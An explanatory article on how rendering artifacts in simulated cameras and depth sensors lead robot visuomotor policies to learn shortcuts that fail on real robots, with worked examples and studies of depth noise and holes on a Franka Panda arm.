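# Vision-based robot policies that rely on artifacts of simulated cameras and depth sensors

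## How does a simulated camera differ from a real one?

A vision-based robot policy, also called a visuomotor policy, is a learned program that takes in what the robot senses at each moment, including camera images, and returns the robot's next action. Many research groups train such policies in a simulator, a program that models a robot and its surroundings, and then run them on a physical robot. The part of the simulator called the renderer computes the simulated camera's images. These images are cleaner and more regular than photographs, and some carry information that no physical sensor could supply. A policy that comes to depend on these properties can succeed in simulation but fail on the physical robot.

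A rendering artifact is any property of a simulated sensor image that results from how the program computed the image and that the real sensor would not reproduce. In everyday use, an artifact is a flaw, but here the term also covers missing flaws, such as a complete absence of noise, because a real camera would not produce a noise-free image.

Most of the differences show up when a robot arm picks up a cube from a table, guided by a camera on its wrist that points past the gripper. Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026), in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, studied this task with a simulated Franka Panda, a common research arm with seven joints. They fitted their model of the wrist camera to a real one, the RealSense D405, which works best between 7 and 50 cm, according to RealSense's *D405 Series* page. The D405 produces a color image and a depth image, in which each pixel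 holds the distance to the surface it shows. The policy must use these images to work out where the cube is relative to the gripper and which way to move.

### Training without a robot

On a real arm, every attempt at the cube takes seconds of machine time, and a bad one can break something. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), gives cost, safety and repeatability as the main reasons for practicing in a simulator instead, where a graphics processor can run thousands of robots at once. Simulating cameras as well requires more computation. Isaac Lab, a widely used framework for robot learning, renders the views from all its simulated cameras in a single pass as one large image. Its *Camera* documentation recommends 512 cameras on a high-end graphics card, and the sample images measure only 80 by 80 pixels.

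Engineers then usually train the policy in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, the simulator returns a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. For the cube, the reward might increase as the gripper approaches and again when the cube leaves the table. The policy receives the rendered images as input, but the simulator often computes the reward from privileged state, which consists of facts such as object positions or contacts that the simulator stores exactly and the real robot cannot observe directly.

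The other way uses a teacher and a student. The teacher is a program, or another policy, that receives the privileged state, including the exact position of the cube. Aljalbout and colleagues note that complete, noise-free information reduces a problem to a simpler mathematical form, in which the teacher doesn't have to estimate what is where. The teacher performs the task many times while the simulator records the images the wrist camera would have produced. The student then learns to predict the teacher's actions from those images.

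In *SimRetract*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed this second route to train a robot arm to take a retractor, the tool that holds a surgical wound open, from a surgeon's hand. Their scripted teacher chose its grasps from the retractor's exact simulated pose. The student received the arm's joint positions, the orientation of the retractor's flat side, and color and depth images from the wrist camera with everything but the retractor blacked out. After 1,500 simulated episodes, the team ran the student on a real arm without further training (zero-shot transfer).

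Neither route requires real images of the task, so any regularities the renderer puts into its images are present in all the experience from which the policy learns the task.

### From light to a color image

In a real camera, light from the cube first passes through a lens. The lens focuses sharply at one distance and blurs anything nearer or farther. It also bends different colors by slightly different amounts, which leaves colored fringes along edges between dark and light. *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data* (2018) reproduces these fringes by shifting and scaling the color channels relative to one another. The image also gets darker toward the corners.

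Behind the lens, a grid of color filters covers the sensor, so each pixel records only one of three colors. The sensor collects light throughout the exposure, and if the arm moves during that time, the cube blurs. Photons arrive at random, so even a uniform patch looks uneven. This shot noise follows a Poisson distribution, so it is larger in bright areas in absolute terms but more visible in dark ones, where it is larger relative to the signal. The electronics add further noise, which NVIDIA's *Omniverse Camera Extension*, a toolkit for simulating these stages, models as Gaussian. The toolkit also simulates how sensors with a high dynamic range compress their internal 20- or 24-bit values into a shorter format, losing fine gradations.

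In a real camera, an image signal processor turns the raw sensor readings into a picture. It fills in each pixel's missing colors from neighboring pixels, scales the color channels so that white surfaces look white under the room's lamps, and applies a tone curve. It also adjusts the exposure to the scene. When a dark gripper fills half the frame, the processor may brighten the whole image, which changes the pixel values of a cube in view even though the cube and the lighting are the same. JPEG compression, where a system uses it, discards more detail and adds artifacts.

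These steps happen in a fixed order, and the order leaves traces. *Sensor Transfer* (2018) writes the camera as a chain of functions applied to a clean image I:

I_camera = color( noise( exposure( blur( aberration( I ) ) ) ) )

In a real camera, noise enters after the lens has blurred the image, so a photograph has soft edges but comparatively fine grain. Adding noise to a render before blurring it blurs the grain too. Adding independent noise to the finished colors is also unrealistic, because a real camera's processor has by then spread each pixel's error over its neighbors. *RealVDeblur* (2026) deals with this by converting a rendered image back to linear sensor values, arranging them in the sensor's one-color-per-pixel grid, adding the noise there, and then processing the result into a picture.

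A renderer computes an image from a description of the scene. A cube in that scene is a handful of triangles with perfectly straight edges and no dust or worn corners. The description also includes how the cube's material scatters light and which lamps light the scene. For each pixel, the program determines which surface lies behind it and how much light leaves that surface toward the camera.

A simulator can render a camera image quickly with a rasterizer or more thoroughly with a path tracer. A rasterizer projects the scene's triangles onto the pixel grid and shades them with a simple formula. A path tracer follows individual light paths through the scene, choosing their bounces at random, and averages the results. Each path is one sample, and the image is grainy when there are few samples. NVIDIA's *RTX* documentation gives a default of one sample per pixel per frame, adjustable up to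 32, for its most accurate interactive mode, after which a neural network removes the grain. Rendered images can therefore have noise too, but its statistics depend on the sampling and the network's estimate of a clean image, not on photons or electronics.

The rendering settings best suited to large-scale training produce the least photographic images. The default mode of Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, combines path tracing with neural rendering to reach real-time speed. NVIDIA's *Omniverse RTX Renderer* overview warns that this may reduce the quality of depth of field and of light scattering beneath surfaces. For training with the renderer in the loop, NVIDIA's *Rendering modes* page suggests a minimal mode that leaves out indirect light and uses a single distant lamp with hard shadows. In that mode, the shaded side of the cube receives no light reflected from the table, and the cube's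 shadow has a sharp edge. Genesis, another simulator, defaults to a rasterizer, which its *Renderers* page recommends for reinforcement learning, while its ray tracer is used for high-quality stills.

To stay fast, some renderers smooth jagged edges by blending in earlier frames, a technique called temporal anti-aliasing. Isaac Lab's *Renderers* page warns that the current frame then contains information from previous ones, and advises developers not to rely on that information for velocity cues. A policy trained on such images could learn to infer motion from a single frame, using cues that are absent on the real robot.

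Most of a real camera's stages are missing from a simulated one unless someone adds them. Simulators built for speed often assume an ideal pinhole, which keeps everything in focus. Aljalbout and colleagues list lens flare and color fringes among the effects that are lost. Isaac Lab can apply exposure, corner darkening and a camera's color response after rendering, but leaves that stage off by default. *Setting up the ZED in Isaac Sim*, a guide from the stereo camera maker Stereolabs, describes the company's add-on for Isaac Sim, which has separate switches for automatic exposure, white balance, noise, motion blur and other effects, nearly all of them on by default.

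Simulating a more realistic scene does not close this gap. *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits of AI-Based Flower and Pod* (2026), a study of plant images, separates differences in what a scene contains from differences in how an image of it forms. Even with a perfect model of the cube, down to the scratches, the simulated image would not have passed through a real lens or sensor.

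### From geometry or matching to depth

Simulated and real cameras measure depth in different ways. A renderer already computes the distance to each surface to determine which surfaces hide others, so a simulator can output the exact distance at every pixel, with no noise or gaps. Isaac Lab can also use the same geometry to output the direction each surface faces and a segmentation mask, an image that labels each pixel with the object it belongs to.

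The D405 has to infer distance from two views. Its two imagers sit 18 mm apart, a spacing known as the baseline, so a corner of the cube appears in slightly different columns of the left and right images. The shift between them, measured in pixels, is the disparity. Keselman, Woodfill and colleagues (2017), in *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras*, give the relation for Intel's cameras as

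z = f × B / d

where z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, B the baseline and d the disparity. The focal length in pixels is half the image width divided by the tangent of half the horizontal viewing angle, by the formula that Intel publishes for calibration. An image 1,280 pixels wide with a 90° view gives 640 pixels, and the D405's slightly narrower 87° gives about 674. Taking the round figure of 640, a cube corner at 20 cm shifts by 57.6 pixels between the two images, and at 40 cm by 28.8.

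The matching is never exact, and a small error in d becomes an error in z. Differentiating the relation gives its size:

depth error = z² × disparity error / (focal length × baseline)

A disparity error of a tenth of a pixel is realistic. Keselman and colleagues measured about that much on an earlier RealSense model, the R200, and according to Intel's *BKMs Tuning RealSense D4xx Cam* guide, a well-calibrated camera of the D405's family should stay below it on a textured target. At 20 cm, the formula gives a depth error of 200² × 0.1 / (640 × 18), or about 0.35 mm. Doubling the distance to 40 cm quadruples the error to 1.4 mm. On a real D405, Rasool and colleagues found that the noise grew with distance to the power of 1.79, close to the theoretical 2.

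A baseline wider than the D405's 18 mm would reduce the error, but a wrist camera gives up some precision so that it can measure at grasping distance. With a baseline of 50 mm, roughly that of the larger D435, the same formula gives an error of 0.13 mm at 20 cm. However, the cube corner would then shift by 160 pixels, and matching hardware searches only a limited range of shifts. The R200, with a 70 mm baseline and a search range of 64 pixels, could measure nothing closer than about half a meter.

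Errors in neighboring pixels of a real depth image are also correlated. The R200 compares small blocks of pixels, so adjacent depth estimates use much of the same image data, and it closes gaps narrower than five pixels between edges. As a result, a real cube's outline in the depth image can differ from its outline in the color image. In a simulator, the two outlines coincide because both images are generated from the same geometry.

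Sometimes there is no usable match. On a plain white tabletop, each patch along a row of pixels looks like the next, so no shift fits better than the others. The R200 addresses this by projecting a pattern of infrared dots onto the scene. The D405, which FRAMOS's *RealSense Depth Camera D405 (camera only)* page lists as passive stereo, relies on the scene's own texture. It can therefore match the edges of a cube painted in a single color, but may fail to match the faces.

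Glossy surfaces cause errors in stereo matching because a highlight, which is a reflection of the lamp, appears at a different place on the surface for each imager. Transparent objects let light from the background through and bend it. *MIR-Depth* (2026) shows reflection and refraction on a clear cup in front of a wrist camera, where reflections leave depth missing and refraction makes the camera return the distance of the background. Depth cameras that emit their own light have a related problem, since a mirror-like surface can deflect the light away from the receiver, as *HDCNet* (2025) notes. In a stereo pair, an object also hides a strip of the background beside it from one imager but not the other.

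The R200 discards matches that look unreliable and never fills the gaps with guesses, according to Keselman and colleagues. RealSense cameras return the value 0 at these pixels, called holes, according to the RealSense calibration guide. A zero read as a distance would place a surface right at the lens, so engineers often also give the policy a validity mask, a second image that marks which depth pixels the camera measured and which are holes. Rasool and colleagues supply one for every camera. A validity mask does not flag pixels where the camera measured the wrong surface, such as the table behind a glass cube, because those pixels count as measured.

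Simulators can imitate some of this. NVIDIA's camera toolkit converts exact distances into disparities and shifts them to the position of a second imager, which opens gaps where one object hides another. It then adds noise and discards pixels where the color image has too little edge contrast. NVIDIA's *Depth Sensors* page shows that Isaac Sim offers both this result and the exact distances, and the engineer picks one. The choice is easy to overlook. Stereolabs' add-on delivers data in three ways, and the company's *ZED Isaac Sim Extension Overview* states that only live streaming to its software involves stereo matching. The other two, which are used for robot learning and for making datasets, deliver the renderer's exact depth under the same camera name.

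### Measuring the gap

Aljalbout and colleagues offer a compact way to state these differences. Let s be the state of the world: where the arm, the cube and the lamp are, and everything else that matters. An observation function O describes what the sensors deliver in that state. Because real sensors are noisy, O(·|s) is a probability distribution over images. The simulator has one such function and the physical robot another, and the perception gap is the average difference between them:

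G_perc = E_s [ D( O_sim(·|s) ‖ O_real(·|s) ) ]

Here D is a measure of how much two distributions differ, and E_s averages over the states that occur in reality. In practice, one could put the arm and the cube in the same positions in simulation and reality, compare the images, and repeat for many arrangements. With perfect simulated depth, the simulated distribution for each state puts all its weight on one image, whereas two real depth images of a motionless cube differ.

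The performance gap concerns what the robot achieves:

G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

π stands for the policy and J for the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. Experimenters mostly report success rates instead. Wang and colleagues' policy grasped the retractor in 94% of simulated trials and 90% of real ones, a gap of four percentage points. A version that they trained on full images, without blacking out the surroundings, reached 88% in simulation and 22% on the robot, a gap of 66 points. From the simulated results alone, the two would have looked almost equally good.

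A wide perception gap need not produce a wide performance gap because, as Aljalbout and colleagues stress, a policy can transfer well if it is robust to the differences between the sensors. The performance gap also includes the effects of errors unrelated to vision, such as wrong friction or slow motors.

For the same reason, a policy's failure on the robot does not show that it used a rendering artifact. The 22% might reflect a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicted the right action in training but not in use. It might equally reflect a broader distribution shift, because the real images contained drapes, hands and shadows unlike anything in training, and the policy handled all of them badly. To distinguish the two explanations, an experiment must change the suspected cue and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

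Rendering artifacts fall into five kinds, though a single image can contain several.

| Kind of artifact | What the simulator delivers | What the real robot gets |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect depth | The exact distance at every pixel | Distances with errors that grow with range, and holes |
| Perfect labels | A segmentation mask that follows the cube's outline to the pixel | A mask that a model estimates, with ragged edges or missing parts |
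| Pixel patterns | Razor-sharp edges, no grain, or grain left over from sampling and denoising | Lens blur, sensor noise and compression marks |
| Regular colors and lighting | The same cube color in every episode, one lamp, hard shadows | Colors that change with exposure, white balance and the light in the room |
| Leaked state | Traces of privileged state or of earlier frames within the image | Only what reached the sensor during the exposure |

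## Why does a policy learn to use a rendering artifact?

Training adjusts a policy to improve its score, which is either the total reward or, for a student, a loss that measures how far its actions are from the teacher's. Neither depends on which part of the image the policy uses. If the sharp edge of a simulated shadow predicts the cube's position as well as the cube's outline does, a policy that uses the shadow scores as well as one that uses the outline. If the shadow predicts it better, the policy that uses the shadow scores better. Testing on new simulated episodes doesn't expose the difference, because the same renderer draws the same sharp shadows in them.

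Researchers call this shortcut learning. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, define it by sorting the factors behind an observation into two groups. The task-relevant factors, u, determine the right action, as the cube's position does. The remaining factors, v, do not, and include the background and the camera's viewpoint. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) writes the ideal as

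P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

where a is the action. Once u is fixed, changing v should leave the policy's actions as they were. A shortcut becomes available when u and v vary together in the training data, for instance when one background texture always accompanies one object.

In a simulator, u and v can become linked in two ways. An engineer may build scenes in which the red cube is always on the left, and more varied scenes would break that link. The renderer can also create a link, because it computes shadows and depth from the cube's exact position. A million more episodes from the same renderer would still contain that link. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a study of robot policies that follow spoken or written instructions, makes the general point that more data reduces shortcut learning only if it adds the relevant variation.

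### A position estimated from two cues

Suppose a policy must estimate x, the cube's sideways distance from the gripper in centimeters. It can use the cube's outline, which gives x plus an error with variance 1, or typically 1 cm. The outline is equally accurate in simulation and on the robot. The policy can also use an artifact, such as the edge of a hard shadow, which in simulation gives x plus an error with variance 0.01, or typically 1 mm. The two errors are independent, and each averages zero.

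If the policy gives the artifact weight w and the honest cue weight 1 − w, its estimate stays unbiased, and its error variance is

w² × (artifact variance) + (1 − w)² × (honest variance)

The best weights are inversely proportional to each cue's variance, so the artifact gets 100 times the weight of the other cue, or 100/101 of the total. The error variance falls to 1/101, or about 0.01.

If several soft lamps in the real room raise the artifact's error variance to 4, the trained weights stay the same. The total error variance becomes (100/101)² × 4 + (1/101)² × 1, or about 3.9, compared with 1.0 for the other cue alone.

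| Weight on the artifact | Error variance in simulation | Error variance on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 100/101, the result of training | 0.01 | 3.92 |
| 0, honest cue only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/5, the best choice for the robot | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The policy with the lowest error on the robot has 65 times the trained policy's error in simulation, so an engineer who selects policies by their simulated score will discard it. The table also shows that the artifact is still informative on the robot. The trained policy fails because it weights the artifact as if it were as accurate there as in simulation. The artifact doesn't have to be very inaccurate for this to happen, since the trained policy does worse than the honest cue alone once the artifact's variance exceeds 1.02.

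Neural networks can favor an artifact even more than this arithmetic justifies. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished how well a cue predicts the answer from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. They trained image classifiers on pictures of a circle and a square whose colors each hinted at the label. When the circle covered more pixels, a standard network relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would, even if the square was the better predictor. On synthetic numerical data, linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it.

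These were classification experiments, but a policy with a camera faces a similar imbalance. The cube may fill a small patch of the image, while the renderer's lighting or lack of noise affects every pixel. It is hard to predict which cues will be easy. Hermann and colleagues cite networks that classify more by texture than by shape, while *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a preference for shape over color. Citing other work, it also suggests that much longer training may weaken such preferences.

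### Observational overfitting

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) found a shortcut of this kind in the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. Their agent earned reward for moving horizontally through a level. They trained it on 47 levels until it reached a reward of 5,000, then tested it on 11 others. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most influence an agent's actions, highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and background textures. Because the game unfolds the same way each time, the timer indicates how far the agent has come and therefore which obstacle is next.

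A saliency map is only suggestive, so the team also trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard containing the timer. It also reached a training reward of 5,000, which proves that the scoreboard was sufficient for the training levels, although the original agent may have used other information too. The team then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. Average reward on the unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. These agents still earned only about a quarter of their training reward on the unseen levels, so the scoreboard explains a small part of the gap between training and unseen levels.

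To study the effect in isolation, Song and colleagues set up a family of problems that share one hidden state s, the same possible actions and the same rewards. Only the observation function φ changes from level to level:

φ_θ(s) = h( f(s), g_θ(s) )

Here θ identifies the level, f produces features that are the same in every level, g_θ produces features that depend on the level, and h combines the two into one observation. In the game, f would produce the character and the enemies, and g_θ would produce the scenery. If a policy does well on the training levels and badly on new ones, the rules of the task cannot be the cause, because they are the same in every level.

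A simulator with fixed rendering settings corresponds to a single value of θ, no matter how many episodes it runs, and the robot's camera corresponds to another. Song and colleagues analyzed training on a single θ for a linear control problem in which f(s) and g_θ(s) each contain enough information to choose the right action. The policy can then take any share of its information from f and the rest from g_θ and perform exactly as well. They proved, for a simplified one-step version, that gradient descent from random starting weights never removes the part of the policy that depends on g_θ.

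Using the artifact improved the training score in the two-cue example, but here a policy can score equally well without it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish these two situations. They call a failure structural if the best predictor on the training data has to use the misleading cue. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors with equally good scores. Which one it returns then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. Structural failures should recur each time an engineer retrains the policy, whereas failures from underspecification may appear in one trained copy and not in the next.

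Varying θ makes the level-dependent features less useful. In another experiment, Song and colleagues gave networks only the output of g_θ, so the networks could succeed only by memorizing each level's observation function. A small convolutional network could do this for 30 levels but not 50, while a deeper design could do it for 2 but not 5. Training on many different renderings can therefore prevent a network from learning a shortcut, but the number required depends on the network. A deeper network is not a dependable remedy, because extra layers reduced overfitting in Song and colleagues' linear problem but increased shortcut bias in Hermann and colleagues' classifiers.

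*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) showed that an agent's own behavior can create the misleading link. In its maze experiment, a colored signal at the start indicates which of two goals is correct. Once an agent has settled on one route per color, its location reveals the color, and it can forget the signal. When added ice pushed agents from one route to the other, they could no longer choose the right goal. The same explanation fits the Sonic timer, which tracks progress only while the agent plays in its usual way. A robot arm that always approaches on the same schedule could likewise learn to use elapsed time as a cue. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) found in three simple environments that a common training formula reduces the effect. The formula scores each action relative to the average for its situation, which gives rare situations more influence.

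*Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin and Rachelson, 2022) describes a method that randomly swaps neighboring positions in a network's internal image features during training, which weakens links between a fixed screen location and the reward. The method improved performance on unseen levels of Procgen, a set of automatically generated games. It also raised accuracy from 81.6% to 91.2% when a network trained on one collection of handwritten digits was tested on another. It is better suited to a cue in a fixed location, such as a timer in a corner, than to an artifact spread over the whole image, such as missing sensor noise, because swapping neighbors would barely alter the latter.

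### A student that copies a better-informed teacher

Imitating a teacher with privileged state gives the student a further incentive to use rendering artifacts. Suppose the gripper hides the cube from the wrist camera, and the cube is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The teacher receives the cube's position and moves left (−1) or right (+1). The student receives the same image either way. If the loss is the squared difference between their actions, the student's best output is 0 (straight ahead), which gives an average loss of 1.

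*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives a similar example on a grid, where the student moves left or right at random until it is close enough to a corner to see whether the goal is there. In general, such a student can learn only the statistical average of the teacher's actions, according to *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025). Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) state in *RAIL* that the lowest achievable imitation loss is above zero if two situations look identical to the student, the teacher acts differently in them, and they occur with nonzero probability.

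Now suppose that the renderer leaves some trace of the cube's position in the image, perhaps only a faint pattern in the pixels, and that it indicates the correct side with probability p. The student's best output becomes 2p − 1 toward the indicated side, and its loss becomes

1 − (2p − 1)² = 4p(1 − p)

A trace that is right 60% of the time reduces the loss from 1 to 0.96, one that is right 90% of the time reduces it to 0.36, and a perfect trace reduces it to 0. In the earlier example, a more accurate genuine cue would have reduced the policy's weight on the artifact. Here there is no genuine cue, so any trace that is right more often than chance lowers the loss.

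A policy trained by reinforcement learning could instead earn its reward by lifting the gripper and looking. A teacher that already has the position never makes that movement, so the student has no example of it to copy. Mammadov and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that observes three cells in front of it and has to turn to find its way. Its teacher observes all the neighboring cells and never needs to turn.

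A student policy can imitate its teacher perfectly if the teacher's action is independent of the teacher's observation once the student's observation is known. A rendered trace can make this condition hold in simulation, but the condition can then fail on the robot because the trace is missing. An imitation loss lower than the camera view should allow is therefore a warning sign.

Some training methods try to keep the teacher from acting on information the student lacks. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) lowers the teacher's reward when the student cannot match its actions. Mammadov and colleagues restrict the teacher to a representation that the student can also compute from its own observations. Neither method would remove a trace of that information left by the renderer. Because the trace is part of the student's observation in simulation, both methods would treat the teacher's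 action as one the student can reproduce.

### Reliance or unfamiliar images

A policy that fails on the robot, like the retractor policy with its 22% success rate, may have failed because it relied on an artifact or only because of distribution shift.

Two policies might both succeed in simulation and fail on the robot for different reasons. One locates the cube by its hard shadow. The other uses the cube's outline, but its network responds erratically to sensor grain. Their real success rates could be identical, but an engineer could tell them apart in the simulator. If the engineer moved the shadow and left the cube in place, the first policy would reach for the wrong spot, while the second would still grasp the cube. Adding realistic grain instead would disrupt only the second policy.

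Changing the cue deliberately matters because a cue and an outcome can go together without one causing the other. Suau gives the example of an agent that must collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. On its usual route, it always has the key when it reaches the door, so its location predicts the reward perfectly. If an experimenter places it beside the door at the start, without the key, the prediction fails. In the mathematics of causation, do(v) means that someone has set v to a value, as opposed to merely observing it. A policy relies on a cue v if

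π(a | u, do(v)) ≠ π(a | u, do(v′))

for some pair of values v and v′, with everything else unchanged.

The new value should resemble those in the policy's training data. Otherwise, the intervention introduces the confusion it is meant to remove. Rasool and colleagues therefore tested policies with depth from another scene as well as with a blank depth image.

Xing and colleagues met this requirement on a real arm. They fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained policy that follows written instructions, on demonstrations that paired viewpoint A with instruction C and viewpoint B with instruction D. Given viewpoint A and instruction D, the policy carried out C. It had encountered both the viewpoint and the instruction in training, but never together. An inability to handle unfamiliar images would not explain why it carried out C in particular. The policy learned this shortcut from real demonstrations,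 so training on real images does not by itself prevent a policy from learning shortcuts.

Success on a real robot doesn't rule out reliance on an artifact either. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that a model can do well on shifted data by accident. A policy that uses the shadow would pass a real-world test in a room with one bright lamp, but fail when someone opened the blinds.

The distinction between the two causes matters when real demonstrations are expensive and no single remedy covers both, because fixing one cause can leave the other in place. Otherwise, an engineer could reasonably ignore it, since the robot drops the cube in either case and retraining on enough varied real images may fix both problems.

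In the two-cue example, suppose the engineer blames the failure on unfamiliar images and adds noise to the simulated color images. This raises the training error variance of the cue that isn't an artifact from 1 to 2. The artifact's weight then increases from 99.0% to 99.5%, and the error variance on the robot rises slightly to 3.96. If the engineer instead degrades the artifact to its real variance of 4 in half of the training episodes, without marking which ones, its average variance in training becomes about 2. Its weight falls to about 33%, and the error variance on the robot falls to 0.89.

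Deleting the suspected cue is also a mistake if the policy was only confused by grain, because it discards useful information and leaves the grain problem in place. *When Listening Becomes Easier* raises a related concern that other tasks may need a camera input that was permanently removed for encouraging shortcuts.

Experiments on real robot arms support choosing a remedy that addresses the cause. Xing and colleagues added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, so that the viewpoint no longer identified the task. Success on the swapped combinations rose from 20% to 75%, and the policy stopped performing the wrong task. In a simulated experiment, they increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own set, and this added variety reduced success on new combinations to zero.

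Looking only at what accompanies failure can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically otherwise. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls occurred more often with a white background. When tested against white, the policy often pulled horizontally even with another book on top, and it succeeded in only 44% of trials. An existing diagnostic method that learns to distinguish failed from successful states appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book. Agia and colleagues instead estimated how each demonstration had affected the policy's success. They removed the most harmful demonstrations, many of them horizontal pulls against white, and retrained the policy, which raised its success rate to 84%.

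The evidence from image classification is broader, but it also shows that general-purpose remedies achieve little. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) separates diversity shift, where features appear in only one of the two settings, from correlation shift, where features appear in both but predict different answers. Sensor grain missing from the renders is a diversity shift, and a shadow that marks the cube's position less reliably on the robot than in simulation is a correlation shift. Most of the algorithms tested beat ordinary training on at most one of the two kinds. On the datasets dominated by diversity shift, the best of 15 specialized algorithms averaged 71.1% accuracy, compared with 70.5% for ordinary training.

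## Which flaws of real depth cameras break a policy trained on perfect depth?

A policy that learned from perfect depth can fail completely on a real depth camera. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation as in Simulation*, trained policies for a robot arm on exact simulated depth images, without color. One task was to put a bowl into a microwave and close the door, and the other was to clear away a fork and a plate. With the simulated view of a RealSense D435 camera, the policies completed 30 of 50 attempts at the microwave task and 21 of 50 at the clearing task. With raw depth from the real camera, they completed none of 30 attempts at either task and never picked up the bowl or the fork.

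Real depth images have two kinds of flaw, which Liu and colleagues call value noise (wrong distances) and hole noise (missing distances). A physical camera produces both at once, so researchers can't tell from a failed trial on raw depth which flaw caused it. Rasool and colleagues measured both flaws on a real camera and reproduced them separately in a simulator.

### A camera model with separate noise and holes

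The team recorded 706 episodes in which a person steered a real Franka Panda arm through tasks such as stacking objects and opening drawers. The arm carried a RealSense D405 on its wrist, and a D435 watched from a fixed mount. To measure the D405's noise, the team followed a 6 cm square of tabletop from frame to frame, fitted a plane to the measured points, and calculated their root-mean-square distance from it. The results fit the formula

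σ(d) = 0.35 mm × (d / 20 cm)^1.79

where σ is the noise and d is the distance to the table. At 14 cm, the wrist camera's median distance in the simulated tasks, this gives 0.19 mm.

Holes followed a different pattern, making up 17.5% of the wrist image at the shortest distances, as much as 22.1% at intermediate ones and only 3.4% at the longest. At the simulated working distance, the fitted model gives 16.4%. The corresponding figures for the D435, which was farther from the scene, are 2.86 mm of noise and 2.1% holes. The wrist camera was therefore about 15 times as precise but had about eight times as many missing pixels.

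The team started with exact depth images of 128 by 128 pixels from the simulator. For noise, they added an independent random error to each pixel, with the size given by the formula. For holes, they divided the image into 256 square blocks and deleted each block with a probability equal to the hole rate, making a new random selection for every frame. At the wrist camera's hole rate, about 42 blocks are missing in each frame on average.

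The policies used ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), an imitation method in which a network predicts a short sequence of actions from each observation. They predicted 16 actions at a time and carried out eight before the next observation. The team compared three encoders, the networks that turn color images into features. ResNet-18 started from random weights, DINOv2 was pretrained on ordinary images, and MoGe-2 started from DINOv2's weights and was then trained to recover 3D geometry. A small extra network processed the depth image and its validity mask and joined the result to the color features.

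All three encoders had to learn PickCube, in which the arm picks up a cube, from 150 demonstrations by a motion planner. ResNet-18 also had to learn StackCube, in which the arm places one cube on another, from 1,000 such demonstrations. For each combination of encoder and depth condition, the team trained eight copies with different random seeds and tested each copy in 200 episodes.

### The cost of each flaw

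Rasool and colleagues define the benefit of depth as the success rate of a policy with depth minus that of a color-only policy with the same encoder and seed, averaged over the eight seeds. When the depth images had the camera's noise but no holes, the benefit was about 10 percentage points for every encoder on PickCube, and 19.3 points on StackCube. Perfect depth gave benefits of 8.2 to 8.8 points on PickCube and 17.1 on StackCube, so removing the noise brought no measurable improvement.

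Much stronger noise did little damage either. At 20 times the measured level, the wrist camera's error was 4.5 mm, and depth still added 11.0 points for ResNet-18, 7.3 for DINOv2 and 5.6 for MoGe-2. The noise had to reach 100 times the measured level, an error of 22 mm, before none of the benefits was statistically significant.

Some of the benefit may come from the extra network rather than from the distances. To check, the team trained policies on a depth image with the same value at every pixel. This changed success on PickCube by −7.1, +3.3 and +2.8 points for the three encoders, and it raised success on StackCube by 9.1 points, about half the benefit of perfect depth on that task. Comparing depth with and without holes avoids this problem, because both policies have the extra network.

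Holes at the camera's real rate, present in both training and testing, reduced success by 11.2, 8.1 and 9.7 points on PickCube and by 12.9 points on StackCube. All four differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With holes, no policy was significantly better than its color-only counterpart. Holes in the wrist camera alone reduced success about as much as holes in both cameras.

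A policy trained on complete depth first encounters holes, or missing pixels, on the robot. To reproduce this, the team took policies trained with the camera's noise but no holes and added holes only at deployment. With 0.5% of the pixels missing, success fell by 3.6 points for ResNet-18, 6.4 for DINOv2 and 10.1 for MoGe-2. With 2% missing, it fell by 10.9, 17.1 and 28.4 points, respectively.

At the camera's real hole rate, the MoGe-2 policy did 27.1 points worse than a policy that had never had depth at all. The DINOv2 policy did 14.2 points worse. ResNet-18's deficit of 4.1 points was not significant. Adding the measured differences to the color-only success rates gives the following picture for PickCube:

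| Encoder | Color only | Complete depth in training and use | Holes in training and use | Complete depth in training, holes in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 47.9% | 57.8% | 46.6% | 43.8% |
| DINOv2 | 76.2% | 86.1% | 78.0% | 62.0% |
| MoGe-2 | 69.0% | 79.0% | 69.3% | 41.9% |

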